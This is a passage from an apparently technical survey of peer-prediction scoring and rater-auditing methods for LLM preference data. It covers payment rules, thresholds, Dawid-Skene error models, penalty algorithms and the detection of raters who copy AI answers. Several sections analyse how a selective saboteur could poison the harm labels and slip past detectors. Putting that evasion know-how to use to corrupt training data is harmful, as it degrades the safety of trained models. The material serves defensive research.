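$$P(s_j = -1 \mid s_i = -1) > P(s_k = -1 \mid s_i = -1)$$

Transitivity is enough because, if $a$ really is better than $b$, then $c$ has a better chance against $b$ than against $a$. If $c$ is the best of the three, it usually beats both, but it beats $b$ more reliably because the gap is wider. If $c$ is in the middle, it usually beats $b$ and loses to $a$. If $c$ is the worst, it usually loses to both, but it loses to $a$ more reliably. Rater $i$ doesn't know the true order, but averaging over all the possibilities preserves the inequality, provided that the raters err independently and the responses look equally promising beforehand.

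When uniform dominance holds, honest reporting is a rater's best response to honest peers. If all raters use the same strategy, then in the only other equilibria everyone either ignores what they saw, which earns nothing, or reports the opposite, which earns as much as honesty. Chen and colleagues also prove that any payment formula that rewards honesty whenever uniform dominance holds must be this one, apart from scaling and added terms that rater $i$ cannot influence.

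A weaker form of transitivity is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, raters correctly compare neighbours in the true order of three items 90% of the time, but correctly compare the best and worst items only 60% of the time. The majority still ranks all three correctly. But after a rater reports $a$ over $b$, the chance that $j$ prefers $c$ to $b$ is about 45%, and the chance that $k$ prefers $c$ to $a$ is about 55%. An honest rater would have an average score of −0.21, and a rater who inverts their preferences would average +0.21.

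Preference data could plausibly contain such triples. Two drafts of the same answer may be easy to compare because they differ by one obvious mistake, while a short refusal and a long, guarded answer differ in so many ways that raters struggle to compare them. A developer who applied the score to these triples would flag the honest raters.

### Testing the payments on sushi and music

To test whether real preferences are orderly enough, Chen and colleagues used a dataset in which 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They focused on 249 women aged 30 to 49 with similar regional backgrounds who had spent more than five minutes on the task. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two peers at random, calculated the payment, and averaged it over 100 draws.

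About 76% of the women had a positive average payment, compared with about half when the researchers replaced everyone's answers with coin tosses. The women's mean payment was 0.137. The result did not depend on choosing a uniform group, since the mean for all 5,000 people was 0.138, with 78.5% positive. It also held even though the data partly violated the theory. For the 249 women, majority preferences were transitive in every triple of sushi, but strongly transitive in only 69% of the triples.

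The other 24% matter more for detection, because these women presumably ranked the sushi sincerely, yet each had an average payment of zero or less. Chance explains much of this, since an average of 100 payments of 2, 0 or −2 typically varies by about 0.14 in either direction, as much as the mean payment. Some of the remaining women may have unusual tastes.

A second test applied a variant of the mechanism for social networks to 1,892 users of the music service Last.fm. The variant pays a person for agreeing with a friend and deducts for agreeing with a stranger. Each user's "report" was whether they listened to a given artist. For Lady Gaga, whom about 32% of users listened to, true reports earned 0.37 on average and 76% of users had a positive payment, while random reports earned almost nothing. Results were weaker for the Beatles, with an average of 0.137 and 68.5% positive, and for artists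 with few listeners. The test shows that the same formula works wherever a developer can identify one peer who is more likely to agree than another, though the reports here were not comparisons.

In both tests, the researchers calculated payments from existing data, so nobody chose an answer with the payment in mind. The results describe the structure of preferences but don't show how raters would behave if they were paid this way.

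### Scoring agreement between whole rankings

A newer mechanism drops both the third response and the deduction. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, ask raters to rank several items and pay them for agreeing with their peers. The score uses the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. If two raters rank the same $M$ responses and the distance between their rankings is $d$, each receives

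$$\binom{M}{2} - 2d$$

Two raters' score is the number of response pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. For example, if one rater ranks four responses $a, b, c, d$ and the other ranks them $a, c, b, d$, they agree on five of the six pairs, so their score is 5 − 1 = 4.

With only two responses, this is simple agreement, which failed for labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" because raters could raise their scores by always giving the more common answer. Comparisons can avoid this problem if the responses look alike beforehand and the developer shuffles them, because neither position is then more likely to hold the better response and a rater has no popular answer to default to. Slight preferences aren't a problem either, because a rater who finds $a$ only slightly better than $b$ still expects a peer to prefer $a$.

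This assumes stochastic order consistency. Suppose $a$ is truly better than $b$, and a rater's private impressions are 7 for $a$, 4 for $b$ and 5 for $c$. Those impressions must be more probable than the same impressions with the scores for $a$ and $b$ swapped. This must hold for every pair of responses and every possible set of impressions. The responses must also be interchangeable before anyone reads them, and raters must err independently.

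Several standard models satisfy the condition, including Thurstone's, in which each impression is the true quality plus a normally distributed error. The condition can fail if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, as Chen and colleagues show with the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than the normal distribution does. They also show that wherever the condition fails, one can construct a case in which honesty is not an equilibrium under any fixed score that compares a rater's ranking with a peer's and favours agreement with a perfectly informed peer.

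Ordinal agreement has an important advantage for a real workforce because it allows raters to differ in skill. The third-response method assumes that two raters who see the same pair are equally likely to be right. Under ordinal agreement, one rater can be nearly infallible and another only slightly better than chance, as long as each is right more often than not.

The expected scores for the illustrative project, with careful peers throughout, are:

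| Rater | Third-response payment | Ordinal agreement on a shared pair |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random or constant | 0 | 0 |
| Inverting | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| Selective, or honest but biased | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The first column assumes three responses per prompt in random order. Its payments vary more because they depend on two peers and range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. To distinguish a careful rater from a random one, a developer would need more than four times as many third-response payments as scores from shared pairs to reach the same confidence.

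### What stochastic dominance adds

The guarantees described so far concern average scores, but raters may care instead about passing a threshold, since a company might dismiss anyone who scores below a minimum or pay a bonus above a cut-off. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for instance, analyses a contract that pays a preference annotator more if their average agreement passes a threshold.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show how such rules can undermine honesty. Suppose a rater and a peer judge the same two pairs, and the developer uses each pair once for the bonus and once for the penalty. The rater gets the lowest possible score, −1, only if they answer the two pairs differently and the peer disagrees with them on both. In the illustrative project, a careful rater would get this score about 5% of the time, while a rater who always picks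 the first response never would. Careful, honest rating earns a higher average score, but someone who would lose their job over a score of −1 is safer always picking the first response without reading.

The stronger guarantee that Zhang and colleagues propose is stochastic dominance. Whatever threshold $w$ the company sets, an honest rater must have at least as good a chance of reaching it as a dishonest one:

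$$P(\text{honest score} \ge w) \ge P(\text{dishonest score} \ge w)$$

Honesty is then the best choice for everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however cautious they are.

Any bounded score can be given this property by turning it into a lottery, where a better score means a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. This lowers the score's sensitivity, which Zhang and colleagues define as the change in a rater's expected score when their effort changes, divided by the score's standard deviation. A single lottery loses the benefit of averaging over many tasks. For plain agreement on $n$ tasks, it divides sensitivity by $\sqrt{n}$, so a score based on 100 tasks becomes ten times less sensitive.

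Splitting the tasks into groups and holding a separate lottery for each recovers some of the lost sensitivity. For correlated agreement, the resulting score is still only half as sensitive as the original. This makes it harder to tell careful raters from careless ones, even if nobody's pay depends on the score.

Zhang and colleagues also designed a method called enforced agreement, which needs no lottery. It fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear. If a rater gives one answer too often, the program flips randomly chosen reports until the totals are right, and only then counts matches with the peer, so overusing the popular answer no longer helps. The researchers proved stochastic dominance for questions with two answers, provided that a rater seeing an answer makes the peer more likely to have seen it too, but the guarantee fails with more than two answers.

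Pairwise comparisons avoid most of this problem. When two answers are equally common and raters are right more than half the time, plain agreement has the dominance property without rounding. Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper extends the result to rankings of any length. The proof turns a dishonest ranking into an honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison, and peers are more likely to agree with the corrected version, so the rater becomes more likely to reach any given score.

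If raters rank different subsets of the responses, the developer has to score each rater against one randomly drawn peer. Adding up a rater's scores against several peers can break the guarantee when some peers are much less accurate than others.

In simulations with 25 raters, the Kendall tau score was the most sensitive of the methods the researchers compared as the number of items grew. They also tested it on the sushi rankings, where the theory's assumptions might not hold. Honest rankings beat the alternatives at most thresholds, though not all. In the simulations, a fully reversed ranking scored worst and a partly shuffled one scored closest to an honest ranking, so a selective rater would probably also be hard to distinguish from an honest one.

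### Acyclic Peer Agreement, a proposal awaiting proof

The theory behind both mechanisms assumes that raters have read the responses and addresses whether they report what they saw. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan want a model in which raters decide both how hard to work and whether to be truthful. The model would use the same assumptions about preferences that developers use to train reward models.

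They name three properties that a good mechanism should have: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. Broadly, these concern raters who answer without looking, raters who misreport, and the reward for working harder, respectively. They "hope to prove" that their own candidate, Acyclic Peer Agreement, has all three properties, so none of them is established yet.

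### Do preference datasets meet the conditions?

Many preference datasets lack the reports that these scores require. A typical record for Direct Preference Optimization has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with one rater's judgment and no third response. Ordinal agreement cannot score that rater, because it needs someone else to have judged the same pair. The third-response method doesn't need a second judgment of the pair, but it needs another response and two more comparisons. *Carrot and Stick* calculates that adding the missing comparisons makes a dataset at most six times as large. That increase is expensive when people do the labelling.

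Having several raters judge each comparison can also improve the trained model. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) proves that if the developer then trains on the majority's choice, the reward model agrees with majority preferences in ways that ordinary training doesn't ensure. A developer who collects several labels for that reason also has the data needed for ordinal agreement, without paying for more labels.

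When the raters are anonymous users of a chatbot, a second opinion may be unavailable. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes instead showing the user responses from two models, one known to be better, and treating a preference for the better model as a sign of a reliable user. This should identify people who click at random, but a selective rater would pass by choosing the better model's response on ordinary prompts.

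A more serious difficulty is that raters can usually tell responses apart before reading them, for example by their length or because one is a refusal. Suppose the longer response is better in 85% of pairs. A careful rater who judges the shorter one better must then still expect a peer to choose the longer one 55% of the time, so an honest report has a negative expected score. As before, the scoring rewards the popular answer, which is now "the longer one" instead of "harmless". Shuffling the responses doesn't help, because raters can still see which one is longer.

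Raters who coordinate on such a feature could outscore careful ones. If everyone ranked responses by length, their reports would never conflict or form a cycle. They would score 1 per shared pair under ordinal agreement and about 0.67 under the third-response method, while careful raters average 0.36 and 0.24, respectively. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that a rater's report depends only on their impression of quality. Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap and call such features cheap signals. Their example is a reviewer who ranks peer reviews by their authors' institutions instead of their quality.

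Finally, both methods assume that everyone's impressions reflect one true ranking. *Carrot and Stick* considers this reasonable for the quality of chatbot responses but not for polarised subjects such as politics. In its example, a phone buyer wants the newest technology, but the buyer's payment depends on two peers who want stability and a low price. If the peers' preferences are the opposite of the buyer's, the buyer loses money by reporting honestly. Raters with different values could have the same problem on pairs about harm. A negative score there may mean only that the developer chose the wrong peers.

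## How does a score become a verdict on one rater?

A developer who has scored every rater must still decide whom to investigate, whose labels to discount and whom to remove. Every score is partly due to chance, so any cut-off will flag some careful raters and miss some bad ones. There are fewer mistakes when the gap between the two groups' average scores is large compared with how much each score varies by chance.

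### Choosing a threshold

In the illustrative project, suppose the developer compares each rater with one careful peer on all 200 pairs and takes the penalty in the bonus-penalty score to be exactly 0.5. Careful raters then average 0.18. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which luck moves a score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

About two-thirds of careful raters therefore score between 0.15 and 0.21. Random raters average 0, with a standard error of 0.035. A threshold of 0.09 wrongly flags about three careful raters in 1,000 and misses about five random ones in 1,000.

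The selective rater's average is 0.144, only 1.1 standard errors below a careful rater's. A threshold halfway between them, at 0.162, flags 29% of careful raters and 71% of selective ones. In a pool of 99 careful raters and one selective rater, the developer would wrongly flag about 29 careful raters and have a 71% chance of catching the selective one. Lowering the threshold to 0.126 reduces the false flags to about five, but also reduces the chance of catching the selective rater to 29%.

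The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of bad raters caught against the share of good raters wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen good rater scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. In the project, the AUC is almost 1 for telling careful raters from random ones and 0.78 for telling careful raters from selective ones.

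AUC does not reflect how rare bad raters are. Even with an AUC of 0.78, if one rater in 100 is selective, about 98% of the people flagged at the halfway threshold would not be selective raters.

### Testing the harm pairs separately

The 180 pairs on which the selective rater is honest add noise to the score but no evidence of bias. When only the 20 pairs about harm are scored, a careful rater still averages 0.18 and the selective rater averages −0.18. The standard error is larger, at 0.104, because there are fewer pairs. But the gap between the two raters is about 3.4 standard errors instead of 1.1, and the AUC rises to 0.99.

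On average, a careful rater matches the peer on 13.6 of the 20 pairs, and the selective rater on 6.4. A developer who tests only this category can flag anyone with nine matches or fewer. That rule catches the selective rater 93% of the time and wrongly flags about three careful raters in 100.

But a saboteur might instead target medical advice, weapons or one political party. If the developer divides the work into ten subjects of 20 pairs each and tests all 100 raters on every subject, that makes 1,000 tests, and the same rule produces about 28 false accusations. Stricter rules reduce that number but catch fewer saboteurs:

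| Flag raters with at most this many matches in 20 | False accusations in 100 tests | False accusations in 1,000 tests | Chance of catching the selective rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.8 | 28 | 93% |
| 7 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 34% |

A developer can avoid this trade-off by collecting more labels, for example by retesting flagged raters. If everyone flagged under the nine-match rule judges another 20 pairs on the same subject, on average fewer than one of the 28 innocent raters will fail again, while the selective rater has an 86% chance of failing both times. This works only if the selective rater doesn't notice the retest and change behaviour.

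The other way is to have more people judge each pair, which averages out the peers' errors. With enough careful peers, the majority is almost always right, so a careful rater matches it on an average of 16 of 20 harm pairs and the selective rater on 4. Flagging anyone with eight matches or fewer would catch 99% of selective raters, with a 10% chance of falsely flagging anyone in 1,000 tests of careful raters.

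Neither remedy can distinguish the selective rater from the honest but biased one, who would fail the same tests.

### Do the scores track quality?

These calculations use an invented project with known error rates. For real scoring methods, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, study how reliably a rater's score reflects the quality of the work they submitted, which they call measurement integrity. The guarantees in peer prediction theory mostly concern what honest raters can expect on average, but an individual rater's score can be far from that average. Burrell and Schoenebeck give the example of a student who has an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F, which is not the same as receiving a B.

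The researchers simulated classes of 500 students who graded one another's assignments. Each student graded four submissions per assignment. Students differed in effort and in how generously they marked, but all reported honestly. The researchers then used the AUC to measure how well each scoring method separated the more accurate half of the class from the less accurate half.

A simple baseline penalised students by the squared distance between their grade and the average grade for the same submission. Its scores tracked accuracy almost perfectly once students had graded enough assignments. Most peer prediction methods did worse than this baseline, and worse even than plain agreement. The exceptions were two information-based scores that the researchers had combined with a statistical model of students' bias and reliability. Results from four semesters of a real algorithms course were noisier,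 but the same five methods performed best.

However, students could easily exploit the simple baseline, improving their rank by moving each grade halfway towards the expected class average. One of the two model-based scores resisted every strategy the researchers tried. Manipulation matters less to a developer who audits old labels than to one who announces a payment rule in advance, so an auditor has more reason to consider the simpler scores.

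*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses measurement integrity in a more practical unit, the share of tasks a developer would have to check against the truth to get equally informative scores. In one simulation, 50 raters each labelled 50 items, with four possible labels and five raters per item. At a moderate level of effort, scores from plain agreement were as informative as checking more than 60% of the tasks, and scores from correlated agreement were as informative as checking slightly less than 50%.

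That ranking reflects the simulation's conditions. Plain agreement is misleading when some labels are much more common than others, but in the simulation the four labels were roughly equally common and everyone reported honestly. Kong's determinant measure, which has some of the strongest theoretical guarantees, did poorly in the same simulations because its scores were too noisy.

### Estimating each rater's errors

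A single score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a rater makes. A rater who calls everything harmless and one who labels at random may both score zero, but a developer would want to respond to them differently. The standard way to recover this detail comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate the error rates of each observer who records patients' answers, even when nobody knows the true answers.

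Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer when each answer is right. For preference pairs, it needs only two numbers per rater $j$:

- $\alpha_j$ is the probability that the rater picks the first response when the first is better.
- $\beta_j$ is the probability that the rater picks the second response when the second is better.

If the developer knew the right answers, they could count each rater's errors, and if they knew the error rates, they could infer the right answers. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the answers and alternates between the two:

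1. For each pair $i$, the developer starts with the share of raters who picked the first response and treats it as $\mu_i$, the probability that the first response is better.
2. In the maximisation step, the developer estimates each rater's error rates from these probabilities. With $y_{ij} = 1$ if rater $j$ picked the first response on pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and with sums over the pairs that rater $j$ judged,

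$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\, y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}$$

3. In the expectation step, the developer updates each $\mu_i$ by Bayes' rule. If $p$ is the overall share of pairs in which the first response is better, $A_i$ is the probability of all the reports on pair $i$ if the first response is better, and $B_i$ is their probability if the second is better, then

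$$\mu_i = \frac{p A_i}{p A_i + (1-p) B_i}$$

4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3, re-estimating $p$ as the average of the $\mu_i$, until the numbers stop changing.

In the specialised subject with five raters, one rater inverts every answer. With many pairs, the first round estimates each careful rater's accuracy at 67% and the inverting rater's at 46%. In the second round, the careful raters' votes count for more, and the estimates move to 76% and 30%. Further rounds bring them close to the true figures of 80% and 20%.

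The algorithm then in effect reverses the inverting rater's labels, which makes them useful. Suppose the careful raters split two against two on a pair and the inverting rater picks the first response. A majority vote would choose the first response, but the model gives the second an 80% chance of being better, because the inverting rater is wrong 80% of the time.

The model's result can also differ from the majority label even when no rater is adversarial. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two raters assign an item to category 1 and a third assigns it to category 2, yet the probability of category 1 is only 11%. This is because category 2 is four times as common, the first two raters often label category 2 items as category 1, and the third rarely labels category 1 items as category 2.

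Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, summarise a rater's matrix in one number,

$$\alpha_j + \beta_j - 1$$

It is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for anyone whose answers don't depend on the truth, and negative for a rater who tends to give the wrong answer. In the illustrative project, careful raters score 0.6, random and constant raters score 0, and the inverting rater scores −0.6. Raykar and Yu rank raters by its square because they want to remove people whose labels carry no information, and the EM algorithm can already reverse an inverting rater's labels. A developer looking for sabotage should keep the sign, because squaring gives the inverting rater the same value as a careful one.

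Reversing labels is riskier than discarding them. If a careful rater scores below chance on a small category through bad luck, reversal turns mostly correct labels into mostly incorrect ones. The method also needs mostly honest raters. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that it can't separate truth from lies if too many raters are adversarial.

A selective rater violates another assumption of the basic model, that each rater's error rates are the same on every item. This rater is right on 148 of 200 pairs, so a single matrix would show 74% accuracy. On a pair about harm, the algorithm would treat the rater's choice as nearly three-to-one evidence for the chosen response, when it is four-to-one evidence against it. A separate matrix for each subject would correct this, but would again leave the developer with few pairs for each estimate and many estimates to check.

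### Penalising outliers without a model of the saboteur

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a rater's behaviour follows stable probabilities, but adversaries can behave arbitrarily. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, therefore assume that most workers are honest and make no assumption about how adversaries behave. They look for workers whose labels conflict with other people's.

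For each task on which workers disagree, the soft-penalty algorithm divides one unit of penalty equally among the workers who gave one answer and another unit equally among those who gave the other. In a four-to-one split, each worker in the majority receives 0.25 and the dissenter receives 1. A worker's final penalty is the average over their tasks.

With five raters per pair and four careful peers, these are the expected penalties in the illustrative project, counting unanimous pairs too:

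| Rater | Expected soft penalty |
|---|---|
| Careful | 0.33 |
| Selective, or honest but biased | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.46 |
| Inverting | 0.59 |

Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if there are no adversaries and honest workers are right more than half the time on average, expected penalties rank workers correctly by accuracy. They also find that when adversaries give the same answer to every task, honest workers receive lower penalties than the adversaries only if the share of honest workers multiplied by their average accuracy exceeds one half. At 80% accuracy, more than 62.5% of workers must be honest, and the requirement is stricter if the adversaries' answer is usually right.

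A rule that flags everyone who always gives the same answer can flag most of the honest workers. If those workers receive only harmless responses, they will correctly label every one harmless. The soft-penalty algorithm does not penalize them if nobody disagrees with them.

Colluders can defeat soft penalties by outnumbering the honest workers on each task. If five honest workers label 500 tasks correctly and ten colluders label the same 500 incorrectly, each honest worker's penalty is 1/5 and each colluder's is only 1/10.

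A hard-penalty version addresses this by assigning the whole unit of penalty on each side to one worker, chosen to spread the penalties as evenly as possible. The ten colluders must then share 500 penalties, or 50 each. If the honest labels came from 100 different workers, those workers would receive only about five each. This version guarantees a limit on how many final answers colluders can corrupt, but it doesn't guarantee that every colluder will be identified.

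On five real datasets, Jagabathula and colleagues removed up to ten workers with the highest penalties and combined the remaining labels. In one task, workers judged whether documents were relevant to a topic, and removing two workers raised the accuracy of majority voting from 74.3% to 80.5%. Across the five datasets, hard penalties improved majority voting by an average of 3.7%.

These figures are optimistic because they are the best results from removing between one and ten workers, and a developer without an answer key could not tell which number was best. Across all the numbers of workers removed, hard penalties matched or improved accuracy in 70% of cases on average and lowered it in the other 30%.

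The algorithms removed workers who gave almost every task the same label and workers whose labels had no relation to the truth. They also removed workers who were accurate on one kind of item but not another, including some who judged whether tweets were positive or negative. Jagabathula and colleagues suggest these workers may have had a different view of a subjective question. In simulations with about 30 adversaries among 100 workers, 6% to 30% of those removed were honest workers with at least 85% accuracy.

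### Removing people, removing labels or weighting them

Expelling a rater also discards their good labels. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether filtering people or individual labels works better. They studied chatbot users who submit messages and mark them as safe or unsafe. Half of the simulated users were helpers, and half were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels. Each user contributed about ten messages.

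Only one user labelled each message, so there were no peers to compare. The researchers instead trained a classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the remaining labels, and counted how often each user disagreed with the predictions. They then filtered the data and trained a final classifier, with these error rates:

| Filtering method | Error with standard trolls | Error with "gaslight" trolls |
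|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove individual labels that disagree | 19% | 31% |
| Remove users who disagree too often | 23% | 38% |
| Remove the worst users, then disagreeing labels from the rest | 12% | 28% |
| Remove the trolls' data with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two filters worked best against standard trolls, and with no trolls it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. But every filter in the table backfired against gaslight trolls, who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because no such messages were correctly labelled. A selective rater could benefit from a similar lack of correct labels in a subject that few honest people label.

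The researchers also tested their approach on 527 messages from the public deployment of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Taking a user's other messages into account made it easier to identify poor ones. These users had not supplied any labels, so the test measured detection of bad messages, not dishonest ratings. Later work, such as *Users as Annotators*, studied preference data.

A developer can also keep every rater and give the less reliable ones less influence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) first run the Dawid-Skene model with three possible answers (either response, or a tie) to infer the preferred response in each pair and a reliability score for each rater. They then weight each training pair by how strongly its raters agree, counting reliable raters more heavily.

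With its scaling coefficient set to 1, the paper's formula gives a pair a weight of 0.88 if five equally reliable raters are unanimous and 0.51 if they split three to two. The model therefore still learns from contested pairs, though less than from clear ones.

The method was tested on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with Direct Preference Optimization, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%, although the model improved on another benchmark.

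Some of the benefit probably comes from dropping ambiguous pairs rather than identifying unreliable raters. The method classified 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties and excluded them, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. Removing only the comparisons in which raters felt least confident raised Llama's win rate to 45.2% and produced about half of the full gain.

The reliability scores are also weak grounds for accusing any one rater. Most MultiPref raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and a few scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of the low scorers had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a developer who expelled them would mainly be removing newcomers.

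The published records for HelpSteer2, the other dataset in the study, don't identify the raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were a person. This gave six "raters" with scores from 0.48 to 0.70. Training still improved on most measures, but a developer can't use a position's score to work out which individual to investigate.

Huang and colleagues used only judgments of helpfulness and didn't add saboteurs to the data, so their results don't show how well weighting protects a model from a selective rater. In the illustrative project, weighting raters in proportion to their overall accuracy would still give the selective rater more than 90% of a careful rater's influence, including on the pairs about harm.

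## What goes wrong when raters use, or are, AI models?

The guarantees of peer prediction require raters to have nothing in common except the pairs they judge. Access to the same AI model undermines the argument from the data-processing inequality, because each rater can expect the other to receive the same answer.

Suppose 30 of the 100 raters in the illustrative project give every pair to the same AI model and submit its answer. The model always gives the same answer to the same pair, is right 70% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to those of the 70 careful raters. Two copiers agree on every pair, so they score 0.50 under the bonus-penalty score. A copier and a careful rater agree on 62% of pairs and score 0.12. Averaged over the whole pool, a copier scores 0.23 and a careful rater 0.16, even though the careful rater is right more often. Copying scores higher than careful work once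 about 14% of a rater's peers copy.

### How common is copying?

Real rates of AI use can be far above 14%. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and looked for pasted text and other signs of AI use. They flagged fewer than 10% of participants on the research platform Prolific but more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, although everyone they recruited had an approval rate above 98%. When they asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged nobody. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste lowered data quality. The groups were small, and the rates are estimates because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

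*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of Prolific participants say they use AI for open-ended questions, and notes that countermeasures reduce this but don't stop it.

Both figures are for written answers. A rater who picks one of two responses doesn't write or paste any text, so the developer may have little to examine except the pattern of choices.

### Why a cheap answer can pay more than a careful one

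Many raters can get an AI model's answer with little effort. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) studied signals of this kind in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, before chatbots were common. One of their examples asks which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine, so an expert who is paid for agreeing with other raters has a reason to answer "Florida".

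In another example, evaluators grade essays and can judge each one by its length, its writing or its quality. Half of the essays are long, half are well written and half are good. Everyone sees an essay's length correctly, 90% of evaluators judge the writing correctly, and 70% judge the quality correctly. If all evaluators use the same approach, the bonus-penalty score gives these results:

| What the evaluators judge | How often two of them agree | Score |
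|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 0.50 |
| Writing | 82% | 0.32 |
| Quality | 58% | 0.08 |

Length has nothing to do with quality in this example, yet judging by length pays six times as much.

Kong and Schoenebeck's solution assumes that people who work harder also know what less careful people would say. Evaluators submit their considered verdict and can also submit the verdicts a hastier reader would give. The payments reward information in the careful verdict that is missing from the hasty ones. In the essay example, comparing evaluators only on essays of the same length and standard of writing means that judging by length or writing earns nothing, while judging by quality still earns 0.05.

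A careful rater may not know what an AI model would output for a preference pair, but the developer can run the model on the pair to find out.

### Comparing raters where the AI gives the same answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, build a scoring method on this idea. Their conditioned correlated agreement mechanism credits raters only for agreement that an AI model's labels cannot explain. It has four steps:

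1. The developer obtains an AI label for each task and groups the tasks by label. For preference pairs, one group contains the pairs on which the AI chose the first response, and the other contains those on which it chose the second.
2. Within each group, the developer works out which combinations of reports occur together more often than chance would produce, as in ordinary correlated agreement. For AI label $z$ and reports $a$ and $b$,

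$$\Delta_z(a,b) = P(a,b \mid z) - P(a \mid z)\,P(b \mid z)$$

A combination counts as agreement if this number is positive.

3. The developer takes a task that the rater and a randomly chosen peer both judged, and awards a point if their reports agree. The developer then compares the rater's report with the peer's report on a different task from the same group, and deducts a point if those agree.
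4. The developer averages the points within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their share of the tasks.

Among the pairs on which the AI chose the first response, a copier always reports "first". The copier's reports therefore match a peer's just as often on different pairs as on the same pair, and the score is zero. In the illustrative project, if the developer uses the same model as the copiers, the scores change as follows:

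| Who is compared | Ordinary score | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| A copier and a careful rater | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

Careful raters lose a little because the AI label already reveals part of what they know about each pair.

The correction is weaker if the developer uses a different model from the one the copiers used. If the two models agree on only 80% of pairs, two copiers still score 0.32 against each other, about twice the score of two careful raters.

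### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues give conditions for two kinds of cheating. Let $s_i$ and $s_j$ be two raters' own signals, $c_i$ and $c_j$ the AI labels they could copy, $z$ the developer's AI label, and $t$ the right answer. The method's model assumes that tasks are alike and that, given the right answer, a rater's own signal is independent of the AI label.

To protect against every possible way of using the AI label, the method needs two strong conditions:

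$$P(c_i, t \mid z) \approx P(c_i \mid z)\,P(t \mid z)$$

$$P(c_i, c_j \mid t, z) \approx P(c_i \mid t, z)\,P(c_j \mid t, z)$$

The first line means that a rater's AI label adds almost no information about the right answer once the developer's AI label is known. The second means that two raters' AI labels share almost no errors beyond those the developer's label predicts.

Small departures from these conditions quickly weaken the guarantee. If each approximation is off by at most 0.01, the theorem's upper limit on a dishonest rater's gain is 0.28 for questions with two answers and 3.25 for a five-point scale. In the five-point case a rater's score cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing unless the conditions hold almost exactly.

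A much weaker condition is enough if cheaters use only what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies. A rater with a naive strategy answers some tasks honestly and fills in the rest with AI labels or noise, without looking at their own signal on those tasks. Honest work then has the highest expected score as long as

$$I(s_i; s_j \mid z) > I(c_i; c_j \mid z) \quad \text{and} \quad I(s_i; s_j \mid z) > I(c_i; s_j \mid z)$$

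where $I$ is the total-variation mutual information within the groups. In words, after the developer accounts for their own AI label, two honest raters must still have more in common than two copiers do, and more than a copier and an honest rater do.

Zhang and colleagues use a counterexample to argue that the strong conditions are necessary against more elaborate strategies. In one version, two raters' own signals match 90% of the time, and honest reporting scores 0.28. But if each rater reports 0 only when their own signal and their AI label are both 0, this removes the cases in which their own signals differed, so their reports always match and the score rises to 0.32.

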